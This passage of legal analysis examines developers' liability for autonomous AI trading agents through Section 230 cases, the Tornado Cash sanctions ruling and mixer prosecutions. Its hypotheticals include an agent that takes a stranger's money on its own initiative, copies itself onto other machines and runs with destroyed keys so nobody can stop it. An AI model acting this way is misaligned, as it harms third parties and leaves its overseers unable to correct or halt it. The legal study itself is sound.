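*Diep v. Apple* shows how Section 230 can apply to a theft of cryptocurrency. In March 2021 Hadona Diep downloaded an app called Toast Plus from Apple's App Store and entered the private key to some cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency later disappeared. The Northern District of California recorded the allegation that the app was a fake copy of a real wallet app. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things*, puts the losses at about $5,000 for Diep and $500,000 for another victim, Ryumei Nagao.

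In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), an unpublished decision that does not set a precedent, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the victims' computer-fraud, privacy and negligence claims. The victims blamed Apple for authorizing the app and for failing to monitor or remove it, which were all decisions about publishing somebody else's product. But Section 230 did not cover Apple's own statements that its store was safe, and Apple's terms of service could not excuse it if those statements were false. The court let the victims rewrite their claims about the statements. The developer in version A would face the same risk if it advertised the agent as safe.

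Section 230 protected Apple because Apple ran the App Store and someone else had made the app. In harm (ii), where the agent takes a stranger's money on its own initiative, the developer's position is closer to that of Toast Plus's makers. They allegedly intended to steal and this developer did not, but that difference concerns fault and does not make the agent's act information from another person.

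Processing payments for an app is also different from listing it. In the casino litigation, players sued Apple, Google and Meta over slot-machine apps that sold virtual chips for real money. The companies processed the purchases and kept 30%. The Northern District of California had earlier held that Section 230 barred claims about promoting the apps, but it let the claims about payments continue because "Payment processing is not an act of publishing." The same gambling laws would apply to PayPal or Stripe, which publish nothing. The companies also argued that their payment systems were neutral tools. The court answered that neutrality helps show who created content but does not turn payment processing into publishing. An appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, when EPIC's *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026) urged the appeals court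 to uphold the ruling.

Harm (ii) fails both requirements. The claim isn't about publishing, because the stranger is complaining about missing money, and the duty not to take other people's property applies to everybody, whether or not they publish anything. The information didn't come from another person, because no third party supplied the decision to take the money. A developer could reply that a cryptocurrency transfer is technically a signed message, so an agent that makes one is only transmitting information. But the same is true of almost everything a computer does, and in the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 doesn't apply merely because third-party content played some part in causing the harm.

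In harm (i), where a thief tells the agent to move stolen money, the instruction at least comes from somebody else. The developer in version A might also argue that it could avoid moving stolen money only by checking every instruction, and that Section 230 forbids courts to require that kind of monitoring. The casino companies made a similar argument, and the district court replied that they could stop processing payments and leave that to others, even if this cost them a lot of money. The developer in version A could likewise stop offering transfers through the website.

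The developers in versions B and C can neither check instructions nor stop the transfers, so a claim against them would have to concern their earlier decision to release an agent that could move money and that nobody could stop. As in *Lemmon*, that is a claim about product design, and the developers made the decision before any user had given the agent an instruction to publish or carry out.

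## Owning code: the Tornado Cash sanctions case

In 2022 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use it. Sanctions law works by freezing property, so users who challenged the ban argued that Treasury had no power over code that nobody can own. A federal appeals court agreed in November 2024.

### How Tornado Cash worked

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone who learns who owns a wallet can look up every payment it has made. To break that trail, Tornado Cash used a set of smart contracts called pools, each of which accepted deposits of one fixed size. Willett and L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash*, a technical review of the project, describe a transfer in roughly these steps:

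1. A user sends, say, 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) to the 100-ether pool and receives a secret note that works like a password.
2. The user waits while other people make deposits. If there is only one depositor, the link is obvious, but with thousands of depositors any of them could be the source.
3. The user sends the pool a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user has a valid note without showing which deposit it came from.
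4. The pool checks the proof and pays 100 ether into a new wallet.

No human takes part on the pool's side. A user who loses the note loses the money.

A new wallet has no ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and sending some from the old wallet would recreate the link that the user wanted to hide. Third parties called relayers solved this problem by submitting the withdrawal and paying the fee, then deducting their costs and a charge from the amount withdrawn. In Willett's simplified example, a network fee of 1 ether and a relayer's charge of 2 leave the user with 97 of the original 100.

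To join the official registry, a relayer had to deposit TORN, a token that the developers created after the pools became immutable. For most relayed withdrawals, the registry charged the relayer a fee and paid it to TORN holders who had locked their tokens in a governance contract. Locking tokens also gave holders a vote in the Tornado Cash DAO, but most never locked theirs. The DAO could approve new projects and change some optional features but had no power over the pools.

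The pools were therefore immutable, but the registry, the governance contract and the relayers' own contracts could be changed. Users could do without all the changeable parts, but Treasury found that about 84% of transactions went through a relayer.

### The designations and the first rulings

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President, in a declared emergency, block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Two presidential orders apply this power to anyone who materially assists certain foreign cyberattacks or the government of North Korea. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides whom to list, and Americans generally may not deal in the property of anyone on the list.

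On 8 August 2022 OFAC sanctioned the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. At least 20 of the contracts were immutable. According to *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, OFAC had concluded that the mixer helped launder more than $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group backed by North Korea. OFAC had traced 2,000 ether from one theft into Tornado Cash in batches of 100. It did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

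In November 2022 OFAC replaced this listing with a new one, which added the North Korea order as a second legal basis. OFAC described Tornado Cash as an entity consisting of its founders, other developers and the DAO, though it did not list any of these people individually. Judge Willett counted 53 listed Ethereum addresses, while a Florida judge counted 91 listed internet addresses. The Florida figure matches the later delisting notice, which includes 90 Ethereum addresses and the website.

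Americans could still read, analyse and teach the code but could not run transactions through it. Anyone with money in a pool needed a licence from OFAC to withdraw it. Six users sued, including Tyler Almeida, who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers.

In *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury*, Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for Treasury on 17 August 2023. Treasury had to show that Tornado Cash was an entity, that the smart contracts were property, and that the entity had an interest in them. Pitman accepted all three points. He found that Tornado Cash was an entity because its founders, developers and DAO had combined for a common purpose. They had advertised jobs and kept a fund to pay key contributors. Most TORN holders never voted, but Pitman compared them to shareholders who skip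 meetings, whose absence does not stop a corporation from being an entity.

Coin Center, a group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, brought a parallel case in Florida, *Coin Center v. Yellen*. Judge T. Kent Wetherell also upheld the sanctions, in an October 2023 decision excerpted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal*. Coin Center argued that the sanctions interfered with freedom of association, because people had used the mixer to donate privately. Wetherell replied that the Constitution gives no one a right to donate through a particular service, and that people could still give privately in other ways. Pitman had rejected a free speech claim for similar reasons.

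### The appeals court's argument

Pitman had deferred heavily to OFAC, asking whether its decision was "plainly inconsistent" with its own regulations. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then reversed Pitman's decision on 26 November 2024. Willett's argument has four premises:

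1. The sanctions statutes let Treasury block only property.
2. Property has to be capable of being owned.
3. Ownership requires at least some dominion over a thing, which typically includes a right to exclude other people from it.
4. Nobody has dominion over the pools, and nobody can exclude anyone from them.

If all four are true, the pools are not property and Treasury cannot block them.

Neither side disputed the first premise. It still leaves Treasury considerable power, because the money inside a pool is property even if the pool is not. L2BEAT describes a user's note as representing ownership of tokens in the pool. Lazarus was already under sanctions, so its ether was blocked wherever it was. In practice, a pool would pay Lazarus anyway, and Willett pointed out that listing the pools had not changed this.

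For the second premise, Willett relied mainly on dictionaries from around 1977 and on Treasury's own brief, which described property as something that can be "made the subject of ownership". Pitman had started from OFAC's regulations, which list dozens of kinds of property, including "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever". Pitman thought the pools' immutability did not matter if they were contracts. Willett answered that everything else on the list is ownable, so the broad phrases at the end must also cover only ownable things. Willett seems right, because an agency cannot use a regulation to gain power over something the statute leaves out.

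Treasury also compared the pools to patents and copyrights, which are intangible but still property. Willett replied that patents have owners, and that the pools earned Tornado Cash nothing. He did not address whether anyone held copyright in the pools' code. A copyright probably would not have mattered, because copyright in a program's text gives its holder no way to stop people from using a copy already running on Ethereum.

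The third premise is easier to attack because it confuses the legal right to exclude people with the practical power to do so. The owner of a stolen car can't keep the thief out of it but still owns it. Tornado Cash's developers, by contrast, gave up their power on purpose. But even an abandoned car can be owned, because whoever finds it can take possession. To show that the pools were *incapable* of being owned, Willett needed the fourth premise to be permanently true, meaning that nobody could ever take control of them again.

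### What the ceremony did

Willett combines two separate events when he writes that more than a thousand volunteers took part in a "trusted setup ceremony" in 2020 to remove anyone's power to update or control the pools.

The ceremony produced cryptographic keys for the zero-knowledge proofs (The Block, *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash completes its trusted set-up ceremony*, 2020). Wang, Cohney and Bonneau explain in *SoK* that such setups create a trapdoor, a secret that destroys the system's security if it leaks. Many people therefore contribute to the keys, so that no one person learns the secret. L2BEAT counts 1,114 contributions over ten days and notes that anyone who knew the secret could forge proofs. A forger could have withdrawn other people's deposits without a note.

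The ceremony ended on 10 May 2020. Eight days later, the developers updated the contract to give up their power to change the pools, according to CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020). Both steps were complete two years before the sanctions, so the mistake does not affect Willett's conclusion. But it matters to anyone who wants to prove they have given up control, because a developer who destroyed the admin key and secretly kept the trapdoor could have emptied the pools without changing any code.

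Treasury also disputed how permanent the contracts were. It told Pitman that Tornado Cash regularly released new contracts and that the older ones stopped working. Willett accepted that developers could disconnect the changeable contracts but not the immutable ones. L2BEAT's review supports this for the core pools, which it describes as having no administrator and no way to pause or upgrade them.

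### Why the pools were neither contracts nor services

Pitman had classed the pools as unilateral contracts, in which one side makes an open offer and anyone can accept it by meeting its terms. The developers had published the code and advertised it for use. The users had themselves compared a smart contract to a vending machine, and Pitman pointed out that a vending machine is this kind of offer.

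Willett replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and that a person who deposits money in an immutable pool is dealing only with software. The owner of a vending machine can restock it, destroy it, or withdraw the offer by turning it off, but nobody can turn off the pools. The operator of a changeable mixer, by contrast, can agree to mix a customer's money and use the software to do it. Some state laws recognize agreements carried out by smart contract, and Willett likewise read those laws as covering two willing parties who use software.

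Willett added that if the developers had ever made an offer, they revoked it by making the code immutable. This argument is weak because, under a legal authority he cites, an offer ends when the person who made it shows an intention not to go through with it. Making the code permanent suggests nearly the opposite. The point about the missing party is better, because a depositor whose withdrawal failed would have trouble identifying anyone who had promised to pay.

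Treasury also argued that the pools were services, which it defined as useful acts done for someone else, usually for a fee. Willett found in the same legal dictionary that a service in this sense means human effort, "such as labor, skill, or advice". The pools involve no human effort. Willett called them a tool that is used in performing a service and starts working only when a user makes a deposit or asks for a withdrawal. Even if the pools did perform services, Tornado Cash would not own them, just as a client has a right to a lawyer's work but does not own the lawyer.

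The human-effort test is questionable because people buy many automated services, and Willett concedes that the pools "provide" services, though he says they are not services themselves. The test also doesn't protect relayers, third parties who charge for submitting withdrawals, because their work looks like a service even under Willett's definition.

### The delisting and the final judgment

The Fifth Circuit sent the case back to Pitman to enter judgment for the users. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025) describes what Treasury did next. The fund is an advocacy group that had filed a brief against the sanctions. On 18 March 2025 Treasury asked Pitman to limit the judgment to the immutable contracts or to allow time for a delisting. Three days later it removed all of Tornado Cash from the sanctions list, including the website and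 the changeable contracts, and said it was using its discretion.

In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice told Pitman the same day that the case was "now moot", meaning that no live dispute remained. The users still wanted a judgment, and Pitman gave them one, noting that Treasury had not ruled out reimposing the sanctions. His order, quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*, set the designation aside as unlawful and permanently barred Treasury from enforcing it. MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reported the ruling on 28 April.

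The Florida case ended that July. CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* reports that the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated Wetherell's decision, so it no longer has legal force. The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions* (2025) reports that both sides had asked for this. *Van Loon* is therefore the only appellate ruling on whether these sanctions were lawful, and courts outside the Fifth Circuit do not have to follow it.

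### What the court left open

Because the property question settled the case, Willett expressly took no position on the other two questions. The first is whether Tornado Cash is an "entity". Judge Edith Jones, also on the panel, was sceptical during oral argument. According to the DeFi Education Fund, she called the sanctions "a solution in search of an entity" and asked whether everyone in the courtroom with a Rolex formed a Rolex entity. Pitman had a fair answer to this, since the people behind Tornado Cash advertised jobs and kept a fund to pay contributors, unlike people who merely own the same watch.

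The fund argues that there is no entity because the protocol would keep running if the developers and the DAO disappeared. That shows that the pools do not depend on an organization, but the organization could still exist. Pitman had distinguished the two, finding that OFAC had identified both the software and a group of people who promoted and governed it.

The second open question is whether Tornado Cash had an "interest" in the pools. Pitman read the word very broadly, as OFAC's regulations define it, and found that the DAO had an interest because relayed withdrawals brought it a regular income. In Willett's reading, the fees came from the registry instead of the pools and went to individual TORN holders who had locked their tokens, and Treasury had not shown that any of those holders were foreign. If a later court agrees with him, Treasury will struggle to prove an interest in the pools,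 but it could still try to prove one in the registry.

Fintech and Digital Assets' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024) called the users' victory provisional and limited, partly because the court had not decided whether Tornado Cash was an entity. Pitman's final judgment later set aside the whole designation. But Treasury might still be able to list the DAO or the changeable contracts under a better-supported order, because neither judge explained why it could not.

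The court in *Van Loon* also did not decide whether the developers broke the law. The users were suing an agency for exceeding its powers, and no developer was a party. Willett mentioned the criminal charges against three developers, including Roman Storm, without suggesting that the ruling affected those charges. The court's reasoning about ownership does not carry over easily to liability, because a person can be liable for damage caused by something they do not own, such as a fire they started.

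Treasury continued to treat a developer differently from the code. In August 2023, it had listed Roman Semenov, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, for supporting the mixer and Lazarus. When OFAC (2025) delisted the mixer, it dropped the cyberattack order as a basis for Semenov's listing but kept the North Korea order. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* still listed him under that programme in October 2025.

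### Whether anyone owns an AI agent

Most AI agents have parts that somebody can own. An agent runs on a machine, and the machine's owner can unplug it, so the agent is more like a vending machine than a Tornado Cash pool. In version A of the trading agent, the developer also has a website, and *Van Loon* does not prevent Treasury from treating a website as property.

In version B, where the developer only published the code and weights, each deployer controls its own copy and can keep others from using it. Treasury could probably block a foreign deployer's machine and the copy on it. Blocking the model everywhere would be much harder, because nobody can exclude the public from weights that anyone can download. The developer might claim copyright in the weights, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects them.

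In version C, where the developer starts the agent and destroys the keys, the answer depends on where the agent runs. If its rules are an immutable program on a blockchain, like those of Suzuki's small agent, *Van Loon* would protect only that program. The computer doing the calculations would still belong to someone, as would any machine the agent copied itself onto.

The agent's wallet contains cryptocurrency, which is property, though it may be unclear whose. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own the money. If the agent takes a stranger's money on its own initiative, as in harm (ii), the stranger still has a claim to that money. The developer in version C may have abandoned the agent's starting funds, or may still own them but be unable to reach them. To block the wallet, Treasury would have to show that a foreign country or national had an interest in it. On Pitman's reading,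 a foreign developer who expected a share of the profits would have such an interest, but one who kept nothing probably would not.

Treasury can also list people. If the thief in harm (i), who tells the agent to move stolen money, worked for a group like Lazarus, Treasury might list a foreign developer for having materially assisted the group. The orders cover "technological support", and the passages that Willett quotes do not require the supporter to have known about the crime. Such a listing can also include wallets, as Semenov's does with eight Ethereum addresses. Destroying the keys would not protect the developer from being listed, although it would leave Treasury unable to make the agent stop.

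Willett said that the pools were not services because they were like a tool that waits for a prompt and because they involved no human effort while they ran. The first reason fits an AI agent badly, since nobody prompted the theft in harm (ii), but the second still applies. A court would have to decide which reason matters more. If it chose human effort, an agent that manages a customer's savings for a fee would not be providing a service in this sense, even though it did the same work as a human adviser.

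The argument about the missing party raises a similar difficulty. Unlike a pool, an agent can bargain, reject an offer and change its terms. In version A, a customer who reaches a deal with the agent can treat the developer as the other party. In version C, no company is behind the agent, so by Willett's reasoning a customer who reached a deal after a week of negotiation would still have no contract.

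## Operating a service or publishing code: the criminal cases

*Van Loon* held that nobody owns the Tornado Cash pools, but a prosecutor only has to prove what the defendant did, not that anyone owns the program. The founders of Tornado Cash published immutable code, but they also ran a website, raised money from investors and created a token. Courts in the United States and the Netherlands have had to decide whether this made them operators of a financial business or only authors of software that criminals misused.

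### The charges against Roman Storm

In August 2023 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov with three conspiracies: to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate sanctions. CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Dev Roman Storm's Criminal Case Will Proceed to Trial* (2024) puts the maximum sentence at 45 years. A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Storm knowingly joined such an agreement, but not that he personally moved any stolen money.

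The money transmitting charge comes from section 1960 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It applies to anyone who knowingly runs, oversees or owns any part of such a business without the required licence or registration, or in the third way listed below. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), there are three ways to violate it:

- under (b)(1)(A), by operating without a licence that a state requires;
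- under (b)(1)(B), by failing to register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers anti-money-laundering rules;
- under (b)(1)(C), by moving funds that the defendant knows to be the proceeds of crime or meant to support it.

Prosecutors charged Storm under 18 U.S.C. § 1960(b)(1)(B) and (C). A person can violate (B) without knowing that any customer is a criminal, but (C) requires knowledge that the money came from a crime or was intended to support one.

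### Whether a money transmitter must control the money

Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the case, arguing that he had only written code and could not control what criminals later did with it. His lawyers contested the money transmitting charge by citing guidance that FinCEN issued in 2019. The guidance classifies someone who accepts cryptocurrency and sends it on in a way that hides its source as a money transmitter, but not someone who only supplies anonymizing software. For crypto wallet providers, one factor is whether the provider has "total independent control" over the customer's money. Many developers concluded that they had no duty to register if they never held users' funds.

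*Tornado Cash: Code Not Speech* (L33tz, 2024) describes the analogies each side offered. The Blockchain Association, an industry group, compared a money transmitter to a delivery driver, who takes possession of the food before handing it over. It argued that someone who drives a hungry friend to the restaurant and back has not transferred any food. Prosecutors replied that a USB cable transfers data and a frying pan transfers heat, though neither controls what it transfers.

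Failla refused to dismiss the case in a telephone ruling on 26 September 2024. Section 1960 defines money transmitting to include "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means", and she said, "A control requirement is not in the statute". She read FinCEN's control test as one of four factors that apply to wallets and not to mixers.

Her reading fits the words of the statute, but the frying pan analogy helps the prosecution less than it seems to. A pan transfers heat without controlling it, but that doesn't mean the pan's manufacturer is cooking. Even if a money transmitter doesn't need to control the money, someone has to run the business that transfers it, and the author of a program may not be running one.

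Failla also ruled that Storm had to know the money came from some crime, though not which one. She held that the sanctions law exemption for "informational materials" did not apply, because the charge concerned laundering through a service that extended beyond the software. She said Tornado Cash was not "an altruistic venture", citing allegations that a venture capital fund had financed it in return for future profits. She was assuming the allegations were true, as judges do at this stage, and made no findings of fact. She said the jury would acquit Storm if it accepted that he was on trial merely for writing code.

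Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* criticizes Failla for interpreting the wrong text. The Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind the registration duty, lets the Treasury decide who must register, so Coin Center argues that the Treasury's regulations should have settled the question. It considers those regulations ambiguous, and courts are supposed to resolve ambiguity in criminal law in the defendant's favour. Coin Center also objects that Failla relied on the statute for money transmission but on regulations for the sanctions exemption, each time choosing the version that was worse for Storm. This is a serious objection to the (B) charge, but Coin Center accepts that the (C) charge might survive because it does not depend on the regulations.

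The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above Failla, has since read section 1960 broadly too. Mustafa Goklu exchanged bitcoin for cash in his car, including about $130,000 for an undercover agent who told him that the bitcoin came from drug trafficking. *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* (Harris, 2026) reports that the court upheld his conviction, reasoning that the funds had moved from a digital wallet to the physical world. But Goklu handled the money himself, so the case does not settle whether someone who never has the money can transmit it.

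### The trial and the verdict

Justice Department policy changed before Storm's case reached a jury. On 7 April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, issued a memorandum, "Ending Regulation By Prosecution". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, which quotes the memorandum, the department would not pursue cryptocurrency exchanges, mixers or wallet services over what their users did, or over "unwitting violations of regulations". On 15 May the Manhattan prosecutors dropped the (B) charge and kept the (C) charge. They told Failla that they and Blanche's office had reviewed the case and found it consistent with the memorandum.

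FinCEN had also told the Justice Department that a similar service, which never held its customers' money, was unlikely to be a money transmitter under FinCEN's usual analysis. Steptoe pointed out that "money transmitting" could therefore have two meanings. A developer might have no duty to register with FinCEN and still commit a crime under section 1960 by knowingly moving criminal funds. Steptoe thought this might be a reasonable result for most DeFi developers, who do not want criminals to use their protocols, but said it left unclear when a developer is responsible for what other people do.

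The trial began in July 2025 and lasted four weeks. Prosecutors argued that Storm had run a business, according to the summary by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*. In their account, he and his co-founders created Tornado Cash's main features, paid for its infrastructure, advertised untraceable transfers and cashed out more than $12 million. More than $1 billion in criminal proceeds passed through the mixer, and Storm knew about many of these transfers. He carried on even after the FBI publicly blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group hackers for a huge theft whose proceeds were going through the mixer.

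The defence replied that Tornado Cash was software and had never been a financial intermediary. According to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), Storm's lawyers said that users always kept control of their own money, and that the developers could not control how anyone used the immutable contracts. They also said that Storm had made no agreement with any criminal and had not profited from other people's use of the protocol.

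The prosecution and the defence each described a real but different part of Tornado Cash. In 2021 hackers stole roughly $200 million from BitMart, a cryptocurrency exchange, and BitMart's lawyer asked Storm to help recover money that had allegedly gone through the mixer. Storm answered that he could not. L33tz reports in *Acquittal For Storm?* that prosecutors called this a lie, since Storm controlled "the Tornado Cash protocol as a whole". L33tz writes for The Rage, a news site sympathetic to the defence, but the criticism of the prosecutors seems fair. Nobody could take money out of the pools without a user's secret note, so Storm's answer was apparently true. The prosecutors had a better argument about the website, which Storm and his partners controlled and most users relied on.

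The parties also disputed what Storm should have done to keep criminals out. The founders had used a filter from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, to block sanctioned wallets on the website. Prosecutors dismissed it as "window dressing". Their expert witness testified that Storm could have made users register, or kept a private database linking deposits to withdrawals. The defence replied that criminals could have avoided any check on the website by calling the contracts directly, and that checks inside the protocol would have made it a different service. L33tz's *Roman Storm Files Motion For Acquittal On All Counts* reports that Failla had said before the trial that Storm had no legal duty to identify his users, and that she was "troubled by the idea of him being convicted" for leaving out something the law did not require.

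On 6 August 2025 the jury found Storm guilty of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business under (C), which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. They gave no reasons, but they may have agreed that Storm knew dirty money was moving through his business and disagreed about whether he meant to help hide it. Prosecutors wanted him jailed immediately, but Failla refused. She said that the stability of the verdict was "very much in play" and that the section 1960 conviction perhaps raised the most interesting legal issues.

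### When keeping a service running becomes a conspiracy

In September 2025, Storm asked Failla to acquit him on all three counts. A judge can do this under Rule 29 of the criminal procedure rules if no rational juror could have found guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even reading the evidence in the prosecution's favour. At the hearing on 9 April 2026, Failla pressed the prosecutor, Ben Arad, to say when Storm's conduct had become criminal.

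Arad conceded that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime. But once Storm knew criminals were using it, Arad said, every step he took to further the service "was a criminal act". Arad said Storm could have avoided this by shutting the service down or walking away from it. According to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*, Arad seemed to say that merely maintaining the mixer was a crime, because a mixer hides stolen money better when it also contains plenty of clean money from honest users. Failla replied that Arad had been doing better before he started talking.

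She compared the founders' improvements to updates of Microsoft Windows, which are useful to criminals and to everyone else. Arad's best example was the registry of relayers, the third parties who submit withdrawals for users, which the founders introduced in March 2022. According to Baydakova's *No Acquittal For Storm Today*, he argued that the registry made users more anonymous and also increased demand for the TORN token, which made the business more profitable. Failla asked whether the founders had designed the registry to help criminals or whether that was only an unfortunate effect, and doubted that there was evidence of such a design. Storm's lawyer Brian Klein said that Storm had earned no fees from the registry, and that illicit funds made up at most 15% of the money passing through Tornado Cash in the period covered by the charges.

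The parties disagree about the role of Storm's failure to prevent misuse. Criminal law seldom punishes people for failing to act unless they had a duty to act, and Failla had said that Storm had no duty to identify users. Conspiracy also requires an agreement, and failing to stop somebody is not enough to make one. The defence said that talk of what Storm "could have" or "should have" done belongs in a negligence case. Failla rejected that description of the prosecution's case because the prosecutors said they were relying on what Storm did, but she added that she might still find that what he did was not enough.

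Storm's lawyer Keri Axel compared him to a merchant who sold sugar to an illegal distillery. The leading case on such sales is *United States v. Falcone* (1940), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that suppliers did not join a conspiracy merely by selling goods that they knew would go into illegal spirits. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could use and had encouraged the orders with discounts. The Court stressed this active promotion and the fact that morphine, unlike sugar, is a restricted drug.

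Storm is somewhere between the two. Mixers are legal, and on the defence's figure at least 85% of the money was clean, so in that respect Tornado Cash resembles sugar. But Storm kept paying for the website through which people used the mixer, whereas a sugar merchant has no contact with the sugar after selling it. The prosecution can also argue that it does not need to prove an agreement between Storm and the hackers. The alleged partners in his section 1960 conspiracy were the other founders, who had certainly agreed to run Tornado Cash together. The harder questions are whether Tornado Cash was a money transmitting business at all, and whether the founders agreed to keep it going to move money they knew was stolen.

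On the first question, Arad compared Tornado Cash to someone who, for a fee, emails instructions for a wire transfer. The website gave instructions to the depositor's wallet, and a relayer sent the withdrawal to the blockchain. The comparison describes a transfer fairly, but the relayers were third parties, so Arad had to treat them as part of the group operating Tornado Cash to attribute their work to the founders.

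The defence also has a technical argument that (C) applies only to businesses registered with FinCEN. This seems weak, because the statute lists (C) as an alternative to (B), and because, if the argument were right, a criminal business could avoid (C) by not registering.

Failla could acquit Storm without deciding any of this. Storm lives in Washington State, and prosecutors had to show that part of the conspiracy took place in the Manhattan court's district. They cited messages to an investor and payments to Infura, a hosting company with a Manhattan bank account, but the defence said none of the payments had gone to that account. An acquittal on this ground would not clarify other developers' liability.

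Lee (2026) reports in *After Tornado Cash Trial Roman Storm 59 page Motion for Acquittal* that two days before the hearing, the prosecutors also argued in writing that *Cox v. Sony*, a new Supreme Court copyright ruling, differed from Storm's case. On 24 April, Failla scheduled a retrial on the two undecided charges for 26 October 2026, unless she granted the acquittal first.

### Pertsev, Samourai Wallet and Bitcoin Fog

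A Dutch court had already convicted the third founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev argued that he could not have prevented the abuse because of how Tornado Cash worked. According to the Dutch judiciary's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024), the court found that the founders had designed the mixer and were completely responsible for how it operated. It also found that if Pertsev had wanted a way to act against abuse, he should have built one in.

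The Dutch court treated the missing safeguards as part of what Pertsev had made, which is almost the reverse of Failla's concern about punishing Storm for leaving out optional safeguards. It held that Tornado Cash itself carried out the laundering, and that Pertsev had "accepted the risk" of obvious use by criminals. Dutch law can treat someone who knowingly accepts a considerable risk of a result as having intended it, so the court did not need to find that he wanted to help thieves.

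The court convicted Pertsev for more than publishing code. He kept developing the mixer until his arrest in August 2022, took part in chats about hacks, and told victims and investigators that he could do nothing for them. By the court's count, at least $1.2 billion from 36 thefts went through the mixer. The judgment does not settle how a Dutch court would treat a developer who released the same pools and then did nothing more.

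Pertsev appealed, and DL News reported that the appeal was still pending in April 2026. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) describes a preparatory hearing at which his lawyers challenged the evidence that the stolen money had passed through Tornado Cash. They also disputed the claim that most users went through the website. That claim was based on 123 records from one relayer in a single week. If the thieves bypassed the website, Pertsev had no practical way to stop them. That would be a good answer to a charge based on control, but not to the lower court's reasoning, which blamed him for designing the system so that he could not intervene.

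Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill founded Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixing service. In July 2025, near the end of Storm's trial, both pleaded guilty to conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that they knew moved criminal proceeds, and prosecutors dropped the money laundering charge. In November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years and Hill to four. Their customers kept their own keys, as Tornado Cash's users did, but Samourai ran the central server that coordinated each mix and could have switched it off. Rodriguez and Hill were therefore more clearly operators than Storm was. Because they pleaded guilty, no appeals court has considered whether coordinating transactions without holding the money counts as transmitting it.

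Bitcoin Fog raised no such question because it was a custodial mixer, meaning that customers handed their bitcoin to the service and trusted it to send the money on. Roman Sterlingov ran it on the darknet from 2011 to 2021, according to the IRS's *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced for money laundering conspiracy* (2024). L33tz and Baydakova give the government's estimate that it processed nearly $336 million, including $78 million linked to darknet markets. A jury convicted Sterlingov of money laundering conspiracy and money transmission offences, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison.

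The federal appeals court in Washington upheld Sterlingov's conviction in September 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found sufficient links to the city and reliable enough forensic evidence tying him to the service. The dispute was over whether he ran the service and whether the case belonged in a Washington court. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on developers of immutable mixers, who are often publicly known and argue that there is nothing to operate.

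### Justice Department policy and the Lewellen case

Shortly after Storm's conviction, the Justice Department said it would bring fewer cases like his. Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of its criminal division, announced in August 2025 that it would not approve new charges under section 1960(b)(1)(C) where software is truly decentralized, only automates transfers between users, and leaves no third party with custody and control of their assets. The policy made control a condition of prosecution, although Failla had refused to read that requirement into section 1960. But a later administration can withdraw the policy, and its announcement did not stop the department from seeking to retry Storm.

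Michael Lewellen sought a more durable answer in court by suing the Justice Department for a declaration that Pharos, a crowdfunding tool he had written for Ethereum, was legal. Pharos never holds users' money, but he had not launched it for fear of prosecution under section 1960. On 26 March 2026 Chief Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal district court in northern Texas, dismissed the suit because Lewellen had not shown a substantial threat of prosecution. Baker McKenzie explains that O'Connor relied on Blanche's memorandum and distinguished Lewellen from the defendants in the mixer cases, whose core conduct was money laundering.

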